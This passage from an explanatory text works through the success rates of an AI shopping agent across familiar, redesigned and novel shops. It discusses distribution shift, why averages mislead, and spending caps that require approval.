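| Similar to training | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Redesigned | 70% | 25% | 45% |
| New in kind | 20% | 5% | 15% |

The agent would complete 81.5% of its orders this year and 70.5% next year, although its environment would have the same seven labels in both years. The description also helps the designer decide what to improve. Raising the success rate on redesigned shops from 70% to 80% would add 2.5 percentage points to this year's completion rate and 4.5 to next year's.

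This approach meets the design criterion better than any of the lists, and it treats the rate of change and the distance from training as quantities instead of yes-or-no labels. It is also much harder to apply than the textbook's labels, which any student can assign in a few minutes. The designer has to estimate next year's shares, and Knight's followers would object that some of these numbers have no sound basis. The group "new in kind" is a catch-all, so the 20% success rate is a guess about shops that nobody has described. Two companies could also choose different ranges and report averages that are not comparable.

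A training distribution may also differ from the conditions an agent will face in ordinary use. Developers may include many rare failures so that the agent can practice recovering from them. Its average performance over that distribution will then not describe its performance in ordinary use.

Averages can also hide expensive mistakes. An agent could raise its success rate by two points and still be worse for its users if it occasionally made a $5,000 purchase that they couldn't cancel. A designer can address this with limits of the kind Dulac-Arnold and colleagues use, such as a cap on what the agent may spend without approval. The designer doesn't need to predict which shops will appear next year to set such a cap, but the agent still has to recognize when it is about to spend money.
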